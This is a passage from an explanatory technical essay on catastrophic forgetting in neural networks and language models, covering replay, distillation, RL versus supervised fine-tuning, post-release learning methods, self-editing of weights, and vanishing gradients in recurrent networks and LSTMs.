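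The main drawback is that every training step requires a gradient for each earlier task, so the twentieth task needs 19 extra gradients per step. On the rotated digits, training took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for plain training and 169 for elastic weight consolidation. Storing more examples raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training photographs in 100 categories, from 49 per cent with 200 examples to 65 per cent with 5,120.

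Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, can protect the old model's outputs instead of its weights. Learning without Forgetting, a 2017 method by Li and Hoiem, keeps a copy of the old model and runs the new task's inputs through it. It then trains the new model to give correct answers for the new task while keeping its outputs for the old tasks close to the copy's. This requires storing the copy and running it on each input, but it doesn't require any old data.

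However, the old model's outputs on new inputs may contain little information about the old task. In the two-weight model, the old model's output for B's input is 0.8. Preserving that output would conflict with B, which requires 0, and would not ensure the correct output for A's input. Learning without Forgetting avoids the conflict by using a separate output layer for each task, but it still preserves the old outputs only on new inputs. Running old inputs through the copy would solve this problem but would require storing those inputs.

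Lopez-Paz and Ranzato object that distillation also preserves the old model's mistakes, so learning a new task can't improve performance on earlier ones. Their own method prevents the losses on earlier tasks from rising but allows them to fall.

In a related technique, developers who train language models with reinforcement learning commonly add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. According to the essay on continual learning, this probably reduces interference.

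### Why perfect retention is hard in general

These methods all reduce forgetting, but none guarantees that a deep network of fixed size will keep every skill through any sequence of tasks. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) argue in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* that such a guarantee would be extremely demanding. For each task, they consider the set of all weight settings that pass some test, such as an error below a fixed limit. An optimal algorithm must always keep its weights where the sets for all tasks so far overlap, whatever sequence it encounters.

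Finding a point in the overlap is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that deciding this is NP-hard when the sets have sufficiently complicated shapes. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Their second result concerns how much an algorithm must remember. In the two-weight model, every setting with a first weight of 1 solves A. These settings form a line, and a later task could require any point on it. An algorithm that remembered only the point (1, 0) could not know that (1, −1.33) also solves A. It needs what Knoblauch and colleagues call perfect memory, meaning enough information to recover every remaining option that some future task could distinguish from the others.

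A single stored example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, is enough to reconstruct the entire line. Knoblauch and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why replay had generally done better than weight penalties in experiments. A penalty relies on an assumed shape for the set of good solutions, and that shape is often wrong. In the swapped example, the solutions to A form a slanted line, but the penalty approximates them with an oval around one point, with its axes parallel to the weight axes.

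The hardness result depends on a strict standard, which places almost no restrictions on the tasks, requires success on every sequence of them, and counts a skill as either retained or lost. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with guarantees, and that nobody had yet looked for such algorithms in continual learning.

The hard case they give also looks easier than they claim. It is a linear model whose error on each example must stay below a limit, so each example puts two linear inequalities on the weights. Linear programming can find weights that satisfy all of the inequalities, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. The argument is more plausible for deep networks, whose sets of good solutions have irregular shapes.

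Peng and colleagues show how much easier the problem becomes if a single solution works for every task. An ideal learner could keep the full set of solutions to the tasks so far and narrow it down with each new task, without forgetting. This is practical for linear regression, where the learner stores one solution and a list of the directions in which the weights can still move without affecting the old answers. The list never grows as tasks are added, though at the start it can contain as many numbers as the square of the number of weights. Peng and colleagues say their ideal learner can't yet be built for deep networks.

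Using simpler sets also makes the problem manageable. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) gives each weight an interval, and together the intervals form a box in which the loss on old tasks stays below a known limit. Training on the next task has to find a smaller box inside this one, so the limit still holds afterward. It is easy to find where boxes overlap.

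However, a box may leave out good solutions. In the swapped example, a box that contained both (0.8, 0.6) and the joint solution (0, 1.67) would also contain (0.8, 1.67), where the network's answer on A is 1.64 instead of 1. A box that protects A must therefore exclude the joint solution, so the network cannot learn B perfectly.

Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how well neural networks learn in practice. Chen and colleagues, whose own memory bound is a worst-case result, note that learning theory had predicted that problems now routine for deep networks would be intractable, yet gradient descent solves a broad class of them very well.

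## Forgetting in large language models and how they learn after release

A finished language model can still do most of what it learned early in training, even though later stages use very different data. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026) that training in stages like this would not work if large models forgot as badly as small networks do.

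### Effects of scale and pretraining

Lampinen thinks much of the earlier research went wrong by studying small networks, some with only a few layers. He points to studies of image tasks in which wider networks forgot less, partly because the gradients of different tasks were sparser and closer to perpendicular, and so interfered less. Random vectors illustrate why width matters, since the cosine of the angle between two random lists of n numbers is typically about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.001 for a million. Real gradients are not random, and similar tasks change the same weights, so the benefit in practice is smaller.

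Lampinen cites evidence that pretraining helps too, with pretrained vision and language models forgetting less than models trained from scratch, and larger models gaining a bigger advantage. In a preprint, he and his colleagues argue that bigger language models learn more in large part because they suffer less interference. A bigger model can retain a rare pattern until the next example of it appears.

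The argument from training pipelines is weaker than the rest, because developers take steps to limit forgetting between stages. For example, the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how a team adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model, by mixing examples from its original training data and text generated by the unmodified model into the new data. Lampinen himself mentions intermediate stages that make the change of data less abrupt. A working pipeline is therefore evidence that developers can control forgetting, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they do nothing.

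*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) examined models with 1 to 7 billion weights as they learned one set of instructions after another. Forgetting was widespread, and within this range larger models forgot more. The paper suggests that this may be because they started from a higher level of performance.

Spare capacity may explain why these findings conflict. In the preprint *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) start from estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained models with 6 million weights mostly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their outputs on earlier kinds of text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had nearly filled its capacity,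 and any improvement in Spanish made its English somewhat worse. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per weight, so by this reasoning it should have plenty of spare capacity. For a model with 8 billion weights, the same text would amount to about 1,900 tokens per weight. Developers train small models for this long because they are cheaper to run, and some are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. Marek and colleagues' experiments went no higher than about a billion weights, so it is far from certain that the pattern holds at larger sizes. If it does, the models that most people can afford to fine-tune are also the ones most likely to forget.

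Unlike the older networks, a language model can also generate its own replay data. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, it produced the title of a medical trial, the start of an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned it on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Plain fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on general knowledge and science questions, but adding a penalty for changing its predictions on text it had generated prevented almost all of the drop.

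They also found that replaying another model's pretraining data with ordinary next-token training made Llama forget more than no replay did, perhaps because Llama had to learn this text as well. When they taught mathematics to a model with 205 million weights, low-rank adapters learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, so limiting the number of trainable weights evidently does not guarantee retention.

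Dividing a model into parts doesn't necessarily prevent forgetting either. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, so different tasks could in principle use different weights. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, finds that these models still forget. Attention mixes several kinds of information before the token reaches the router, so one expert can receive very different training signals.

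Estimates of forgetting also depend on how it is counted. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly both before and after further training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others, which the average would not show. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counts answers that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. Further pretraining on a specialised field caused moderate forgetting. Instruction tuning, and supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning applied to base models, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, along with moderate to large gains in maths and logic. This fits Lampinen's more careful claim that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced interference but not eliminated it.

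### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Scores on older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. In maths, even a small gain on the new task from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

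Their explanation is that supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers that someone else wrote, even if the model was very unlikely to give them itself. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy data.

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, X and Y, and a model gives X half the time and Y a tenth of the time. Idealised reinforcement learning makes both answers more likely while keeping X five times as likely as Y. Supervised fine-tuning on a data set that happens to contain only Y makes Y more likely at the expense of X.

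| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (right) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Y (right) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Anything else (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both trained models are right 96 per cent of the time, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is about three times as large after supervised fine-tuning (1.96) as after reinforcement learning (0.64).

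Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much a model forgets. To test this thoroughly, they used a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The distance accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor. Even when each change was weighted by its Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation, it accounted for only 58 per cent in the small network.

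They also tested whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible for the reduced forgetting. In the digit task they could work out which correct labels lay closest to the original model's outputs, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement-learning result. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model learns from, and a developer could in principle get the benefit without using reinforcement learning.

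*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two methods across several tasks and model families and also traced the difference mainly to on-policy data. It found that this data need not be perfectly fresh, since answers sampled at the start of each pass through the dataset could be enough. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another with reinforcement learning and saw little forgetting, but forgetting returned when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning.

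Reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's existing circuits less than supervised training does. Circuits are groups of components that work together on a task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was fine-tuned on science questions, supervised training taught it the new task faster than reinforcement learning did but disrupted more of the original circuit. The study, listed by the ICML conference, covers only one small model and one kind of task, and the link between damaged circuits and forgetting is so far only a correlation.

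In the preprint *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubt that reinforcement learning generally protects models from forgetting. They object that some of the tests supporting this view used data sets two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining, and that one study relied on a single jigsaw task. They chose five newer image-and-text tasks, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts, for which the model gave the correct answers low probability. Models trained on these tasks with standard reinforcement learning forgot catastrophically.

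The example with X and Y suggests how both results could be right. If the model had initially answered correctly only 1 per cent of the time, any method that raised this to 96 per cent would have to move the model by a divergence of at least 3.13, further than supervised fine-tuning moved it in the original example. Reinforcement learning can find a nearby solution only if one exists, and for a very unfamiliar task there may be none.

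Luo and colleagues give another reason. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning limits how much the model changes on the new task's inputs, while forgetting depends on how much it changes on the old ones. They prove that the average loss of reward on an old task is at most

B √(H·D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002, the loss is at most 0.1. With answers of 1,000 tokens the limit rises to 0.32, so the guarantee gets weaker for models that write long chains of thought.

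D requires data from the old task, which the developer may not have. Their method therefore marks the weights that moved most during each earlier task and penalises later changes to them. This reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. Its success is a little surprising because weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

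Like the small network that relearned its sums, a language model can fail a task while retaining some of the knowledge it needs. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained models on artificial data to track what happened to particular facts. The first few training steps on a new task disrupted what they call task alignment, roughly the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a given kind of request. Performance on the old task fell steeply, although much of the knowledge seemed intact. Freezing the bottom layers during later training substantially reduced the drop.

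*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites two kinds of evidence that such losses are reversible. Rewording the prompt can sometimes bring back a lost ability, and so can brief training on a few old examples. A single accuracy score doesn't show whether knowledge is hidden or erased, so some published figures for forgetting probably overstate how much is gone. A developer can restore lost access with little effort, but needs the fact itself to restore one the model no longer holds.

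### Routes already in commercial use

Forgetting is one reason most commercial systems do not change their weights in response to each user. They learn after release mainly by putting information into the context or by keeping written notes. At least one company, Cursor, which makes a code editor, also retrains a model several times a day on data from its customers. The other methods are still at the research stage: trained key-value memories, sparse memory fine-tuning, self-distillation as a way to learn from use, Nested Learning, the Synapse method and direct weight editing.

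The simplest way for a model to learn after release is to use a long context. An agent that can see the record of its earlier attempts may avoid repeating a mistake, and because its weights don't change, it doesn't forget what it learned in training. But the vectors stored for each token take up a lot of memory. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers would have to store about 236 billion numbers for a context of 100,000 tokens, which is more than GPT-3's 175 billion weights. Newer designs store less per token.

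Models also use facts in their context unevenly. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave three models facts about invented future events. With the best methods that placed the facts in the prompt, the models correctly answered 91 per cent of direct questions, such as where a typhoon struck, but only 33 per cent of questions about an event's likely consequences.

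Written notes last longer than a conversation. Coding agents read instruction files, often called CLAUDE.md or SKILL.md, that record how a project works or how to do a certain task, much like the notes chatbots keep about their users. A person or the model can write these files, and they are easy to read, correct and delete. But someone has to recognise which lessons are worth writing down, and the system has to find the right note later. Lampinen points out that no context has room for every note and document a system might accumulate.

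Cursor updates the weights of Composer, its coding model, through reinforcement learning on data from real coding sessions, and it has released new versions as often as every five hours. Each version is frozen while people use it, and what it has learned from one customer's sessions reaches everyone. The sessions come from a very recent version of the same model, so the data are close to on-policy, which should help limit forgetting. Coding suits this approach unusually well because programs run or fail and users keep or discard changes. In many other kinds of work, it is much harder to tell whether an answer was good.

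Learning in the weights also requires storage and work, which are a further obstacle, particularly if each user has a different model. A separate copy of Llama 3.1 405B would take 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A low-rank adapter a thousandth of that size would take less than one gigabyte, but somebody would still have to train and test it. Lampinen expects this kind of learning to become more practical because the model size needed for a given level of performance keeps falling.

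### Storing new information in trained memories

Cartridges, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a middle option between putting a document in a model's context and changing the model's weights. A transformer normally stores vectors called keys and values for each of the document's tokens. A Cartridge replaces these with a much smaller, fixed set, which the developer trains in advance while the model's weights stay frozen. The model first generates practice conversations about the document. Training then adjusts the set until the model's next-token probabilities match those it would give with the whole document in its context.

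In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, Cartridges did about as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. The system can load a document's Cartridge whenever a user asks about that document. But each document or collection needs its own training run, so the method is better suited to a legal archive that many people consult than to a remark a user made a minute ago. Lampinen notes that separately compressed memories can sometimes be combined, which would let a system build up knowledge piece by piece.

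Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only a few of a model's weights. It requires a model with memory layers, which contain a very large table of slots. The model reads only a handful of these slots for each token. When new data arrive, the method trains only the slots that the model uses heavily for those data but little for ordinary text. This is a learned form of the old idea that only a few units should respond to each input.

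Lin and colleagues tested sparse memory fine-tuning in 2025 by teaching a model new facts and then asking it general-knowledge questions it had previously answered well. Its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with low-rank adapters and 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning, although it learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. This last method requires memory layers, which most language models lack, so developers could not simply apply it to the models they already have. It is also unclear whether a skill, which may draw on the whole network, could be stored in a few memory slots as well as a fact can.

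Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, would remove the sharp boundary between weights and context. The network contains several blocks of memory that change at different rates. One might change every few tokens, another every few thousand and a third hardly ever, so that fast blocks could track the current text while slow ones kept what remained useful. Lampinen finds the general idea attractive because brains have no such boundary, and connections between neurons change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime. Google's test model, Hope, did well against other designs of similar size, but it had only around a billion weights.

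### Moving information from the context into the weights

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. Suppose a user explains that a company writes all its dates with the year first. Only the copy is given this explanation. Training pushes the model's output probabilities towards the copy's until the model writes dates correctly without the explanation. If the model generates the practice answers itself, the data are on-policy, and the trained model should stay relatively close to the original.

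*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists some of the drawbacks. The copy has to process every example too, the results depend on the training schedule, and the model tends to pick up the copy's style along with its knowledge. The paper's alternative is to have the latest model answer some old prompts, keep the answers that score well and mix them into ordinary fine-tuning. Using answers that scored badly gave worse results than simply replaying stored examples. The paper presents this as proof that the benefit comes from using on-policy data, but it seems to me to be evidence against that, at least in part, because on-policy answers were not enough unless they were also good.

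Zheng, Shao and colleagues developed a method called Synapse, which uses a second, larger model as a teacher. The teacher writes long news articles from a list of new facts, and the smaller model trains on them as it would in pretraining. The teacher also writes questions, each with a good answer that includes the reasoning and a bad one that is outdated, made up or needlessly evasive. The smaller model then learns to prefer the good answers. For questions with no known answer, the preferred response is to admit this.

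They tested Synapse on events set between 2030 and 2035, such as elections, storms and World Cups, which no model could have seen in training. The teacher wrote 210 articles covering 542 new facts, using about 235,000 words, or more than 400 per fact. The preference training used about 28,000 more examples. After training, the three models, which had between 4 and 8 billion weights, answered 65 to 79 per cent of the questions correctly. This was on average about 14 percentage points more than with the best methods that put facts in the prompt. Most of the gain was on questions about consequences.

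Synapse was worse at direct questions, largely because the models had trouble with exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Putting ten relevant facts back into the context fixed this. A practical system would probably combine the two, with the weights supplying a general grasp of events and the context supplying the figures.

The same experiments measured what the models lost. MMLU-Pro is a test of academic knowledge, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

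| Model and test | Before | After training on events only | After adding general training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 44.5% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, MMLU-Pro | 40.9% | 35.5% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFBench | 22.8% | 14.0% | 24.8% |

General data made up half of the preference training data in the last column. Mixing in general data this way is a form of replay, and it recovered only part of the loss in two of the three models.

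Zheng, Shao and colleagues trained Llama on 100 false facts about real things. Before training, it correctly answered 54 per cent of questions about similar but unchanged facts. That fell to 10 per cent after training on the false facts alone, but only to 52 per cent when the training also included examples of facts that had stayed the same. A hundred facts can hardly have filled the model's memory, so it may mostly have learned a habit of giving altered answers.

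Each of these experiments added its facts in one batch. A system that learned from the news would have to repeat the process every week or month. If it lost two or three points each time, the losses would soon add up. Synapse's results don't show whether the losses would accumulate or level off.

### Models that edit weights directly

Two groups reported in November 2026 that a language model can improve a model's weights without training in the usual sense. The better documented report is a preprint by Fan, He and colleagues (2026), *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice maths problems, and a programming environment that blocked gradients and optimisers. The model could inspect the vectors inside its layers, write code to change its weights, and compare the edited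 version with the original on the same problems. It could run itself up to 20 times in a session.

One tool reduced a layer's output in a chosen direction. For example, if the output is (4, 3) and the model weakens the first direction by a quarter, the output becomes (3, 3). The model had to work out which direction was causing a problem and then test whether weakening it helped.

The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 unseen problems. The original model often got stuck, in one case repeating the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. Fewer of the edited model's answers ran out of space, so some of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than from new knowledge of mathematics.

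The result was less cumulative than Fan and colleagues make it sound when they write that the model's accuracy only rises over eight consecutive sessions. Five sessions ended without an edit, and every session started from the original weights, so the best edit did not build on the earlier ones. Versions of the model with 4 and 9 billion weights made random changes that damaged them, and the smallest, with 2 billion, made no edits.

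In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight table in a copy of the model with strong random noise, and the damaged copy then solved almost nothing. The undamaged model found the faulty table and wrote new values for it without using the originals. This restored a third of the maths answers in the test and 83 per cent of the original accuracy on six sets of image questions. The diagnosis is impressive, but the fault was confined to one place. Catastrophic forgetting changes many weights, and it is much less clear that a model could find and undo those changes by inspection.

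The other report comes from a group at MIT. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom, says the group had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Here too the edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly, and Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. The newspaper found no independent replication of Fan and colleagues' result. Both groups have shown that a model can sometimes find and correct a specific fault in a set of weights, which is much less than learning a new subject from experience.

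## Why recurrent networks are hard to train over long sequences

Recurrent networks hold new information in their state, but training first has to find weights that keep the right information there. If a name on page 1 determines the right answer on page 3, training has to use the error on page 3 to adjust how the network processes the name.

### Backpropagation through time

With W now standing for the weights on the previous state and U for those on the input, the recurrence given earlier is

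hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

The function f applies to each unit separately.

Ordinary backpropagation goes from the last layer of a network to the first, but a recurrent network is a loop. Backpropagation through time unrolls the loop by treating each step as a separate layer, so a text of 4,096 tokens gives a network 4,096 layers deep. The algorithm runs the network forwards and stores every state. It then finds how the loss depends on the last state and works back one step at a time, multiplying by the derivative of each state with respect to the one before. All the steps share the same weights, so the gradient for those weights is the sum of what each step contributes.

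The recurrent network in the earlier example halved its state at each step and added the input, so the inputs 8, 0, 0 gave the states 8, 4, 2. Suppose the last state should have been 3. The derivative of the squared error with respect to that state is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. Each step back multiplies this by the recurrent weight, 0.5, which gives −1 at the second state and −0.5 at the first. Because the weight multiplied the previous state at every step, its gradient is the sum of each derivative times the previous state, or (−2 × 4) + (−1 × 8) + (−0.5 × 0) = −16. The gradient is negative, so the weight should rise, and a value of about 0.61 would make the last state 3.

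The stored states take up memory until the backward pass reaches them. A network with 1,000 units has to keep about 4.1 million numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens, and twice as many for a text twice as long.

### How the signal vanishes or explodes

In *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Hochreiter (1991) investigated why recurrent networks were slow to learn to retain information. He observed that in a randomly chosen network, an input from the distant past usually has very little influence on the present state. Backpropagation therefore assigns that input almost none of the error, even when the correct output depends on it.

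The cause is repeated multiplication. The effect of the state at step k on the state at a later step t is

∂hₜ/∂hₖ = Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ … Jₖ₊₁, where Jᵢ = diag(f′ᵢ) W

Each J is a Jacobian, a matrix of how much a small change in each unit at the previous step affects every unit at the current step. It combines the weights W with f′ᵢ, the slopes of f at step i.

For a single unit without f, every J equals the weight w, so the product over 100 steps is w¹⁰⁰. A weight of 0.9 multiplies the signal by 0.000027, and a weight of 1.1 multiplies it by about 13,800. Weights closer to 1 change the signal much less, with 0.99 leaving 37 per cent of it and 1.01 multiplying it by 2.7. But over 1,000 steps, even these weights multiply the signal by 0.00004 and 21,000.

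When the signal from distant steps vanishes, recent steps still contribute to the gradient. With a weight of 0.9 and steps that would otherwise count equally, the last ten steps of a long sequence supply 65 per cent of the gradient, and everything more than 50 steps back supplies half a per cent. The network therefore learns short-range patterns but learns little about long-range ones. Hochreiter points out in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that a larger learning rate doesn't help, because it leaves the ratio of long-range to short-range contributions unchanged.

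Larger weights don't reliably help either. The logistic function has a slope of at most 0.25, so a single unit needs a weight of at least 4 to keep the signal from shrinking. But a large weight pushes the unit into the flat part of the curve. With a weight of 8 and no other input, the unit's output settles just below 1, where the slope is about 0.0003, so each step multiplies the signal by only 0.003.

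In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) derive conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients in networks with many units. The signal is certain to vanish over long distances if the most W can stretch any vector is less than 1 divided by the steepest slope of f. This limit is 4 for the logistic function and 1 for tanh, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Gradients can explode only if the maximum stretch is above the limit, and even then they may not. The paper states these conditions in terms of W's largest eigenvalue, but the proof for nonlinear networks depends on the maximum stretch, which can be larger. In the same network, the signal can also fade along some directions while exploding along others.

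### Why a stable memory is hard to learn

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) showed that weights that help a network remember can also make the gradient vanish. They wanted a network that could store information for any length of time, ignore noise and learn in a reasonable time. Their simplest test was a single tanh unit that had to store one bit. If the unit's weight on its own output is above 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative. The sign of the output stores the bit, and small random inputs can't flip it.

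If a tanh unit feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 1.25, the output settles at 0.71 or −0.71. The slope of tanh there is about 0.50, so each step back in time multiplies the training signal by 0.62, even though the weight is above 1. After 20 steps, 0.007% of the signal is left. A weight of 2 makes the memory harder to disturb, but each step then multiplies the signal by 0.17.

A stable state resists noise because it pulls nearby states back towards it. This pull also cancels the effect of small changes in earlier states, which is what a gradient measures. Bengio and colleagues proved that the gradient with respect to the distant past goes to zero in any system that stores information robustly in this way. Outside the region where the pull works, small disturbances grow, and noise can push the system into the wrong state.

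Recurrent networks are hard to train when one part of the network has to detect an event and another has to remember it. Before the second part can remember anything, the event has no effect on the final error, so the first part gets no useful training signal. Once the second part stores information reliably, the signal vanishes on its way back to the first.

The experiments matched the theory, with gradient descent becoming less likely to find a solution as the sequences got longer, even for a single unit. Bengio and colleagues noted that this did not make training impossible. Starting with short sequences often brought the weights quickly into the right range, though many problems have no short version. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes instead of following the gradient, did well on all three test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods.

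### Clipping and starting weights

Gradient clipping is a simple remedy for exploding gradients. It sets a maximum length for the gradient and scales any longer one down to that length. Suppose a linear unit starts at 1, receives no input and should still be at 1 after 100 time steps, so the ideal weight is 1. If the weight is 1.1, the final state is about 13,800, and the gradient of the squared error is about 35 billion. With a step size of 0.01, a single update would change the weight by about 345 million. If the gradient is clipped to a maximum length of 1, the first update moves the weight from 1.1 to 1.09, and nine more bring it to 1.

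Pascanu and colleagues describe the loss as a landscape with a steep wall. An ordinary step at the wall moves the weights far away, while a clipped step leaves them in the smooth region nearby. When they trained a network to predict the next character of English text, clipping reduced the test loss from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. The training loss also fell, which suggests that clipping made the network easier to train and did not just prevent overfitting. *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* (2026) extends the method to treat a table of weights as a matrix instead of one long list.

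Clipping can't restore a signal that has vanished. If the weight in the example is 0.9, the gradient is only −0.006, and each update raises the weight by 0.00006. Pascanu and colleagues also trained networks on long streams of symbols in which an A or a B appeared near the beginning and another in the middle. At the end, the network had to identify the two letters in order. On sequences of more than 20 steps, training failed with or without clipping. They then added a penalty that keeps the signal at roughly the same size from one step to the next, and training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. On ordinary text, the penalty lowered the loss only from 1.42 to 1.41, probably because the next character can mostly be predicted from nearby ones.

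Another approach is to start with weights that neither shrink nor stretch the signal, such as an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. This gives training a usable signal at the start, but the slopes of f can still shrink it, and training can move the weights away from their starting values. A penalty that keeps the weights small prevents explosions, but it also makes the network's stored information decay exponentially.

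A developer can also use leaky units, which keep a fixed share of their old value at each step and take the rest from new input. If a unit keeps 99 per cent, 37 per cent of the original value remains after 100 steps. Bengio, Boulanger-Lewandowski and Pascanu (2012), in *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks*, tested leaky units together with clipping and several other techniques, and the combination generally lowered the error on text and music. But important and unimportant inputs decay at the same rate in a leaky unit.

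### The LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, learns what to keep. Its memory cells follow the rule

cₜ = gₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ zₜ

Here c is the value in the cell and z is the new information that could be added to it. The input gate, i, controls how much of z enters the cell. The forget gate, g, controls how much of the old value stays, so a value of 1 keeps everything and 0 erases it. An output gate controls how much of the cell's value the rest of the network receives. At every step, the network computes each gate as a number between 0 and 1 from the current input and its own previous output. The original version had no forget gate and always kept the whole old value.

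If the new information at three successive steps is 8, 5 and 3, and only the 8 matters, the network can open the input gate at the first step and close it afterwards. With the forget gate at 1, the cell contains 8 at all three steps.

The training signal that passes back through the cell is multiplied only by the forget gate, not by W or the slope of f. If the forget gate stays at 1, the signal keeps its full strength over any number of steps. This does not contradict the 1994 theorem about stable memories, because such a cell has no stable state that pulls it back. If the input gate were left open, the cell would add up every irrelevant input. Closing that gate protects the cell from noise, as a stable state otherwise would.

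Hochreiter compared the designs on two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols, which always matched each other. To predict the last symbol, a network had to remember the first. With a gap of 100 steps, an ordinary recurrent network trained with backpropagation through time failed in every trial, while an LSTM with about the same number of weights succeeded in every trial. In a harder version with random symbols in between, the LSTM learned to handle gaps of up to 1,000 steps. Its learning time grew slowly, from 30,000 training sequences for gaps of about 50 steps to 49,000 for gaps of 1,000. These artificial tasks require remembering only one fact, so they provide little evidence of how much an LSTM can store at once.

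An LSTM's forget gate has to stay very close to 1 to preserve a signal over many steps. A forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.000027 of the signal after 100 steps, just as a weight of 0.9 would. To keep 90 per cent of it over 1,000 steps, the gate has to stay at about 0.9999. Gradients can also still explode, because they flow back through the gates, which depend on earlier outputs through ordinary weights. Pascanu and colleagues note that the LSTM does not directly address exploding gradients, so it makes sense to combine it with clipping.

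### Shorter windows and forward derivatives

The methods so far still require the network to store every state. Truncated backpropagation through time goes back only a fixed number of steps. With a window of 20 steps, the network needs to store only the last 20 states, however long the text is. The window also limits explosions, since a signal that grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step grows by a factor of at most about 6.7 over 20 steps. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) traces the method to Ronald Williams and David Zipser in 1989.

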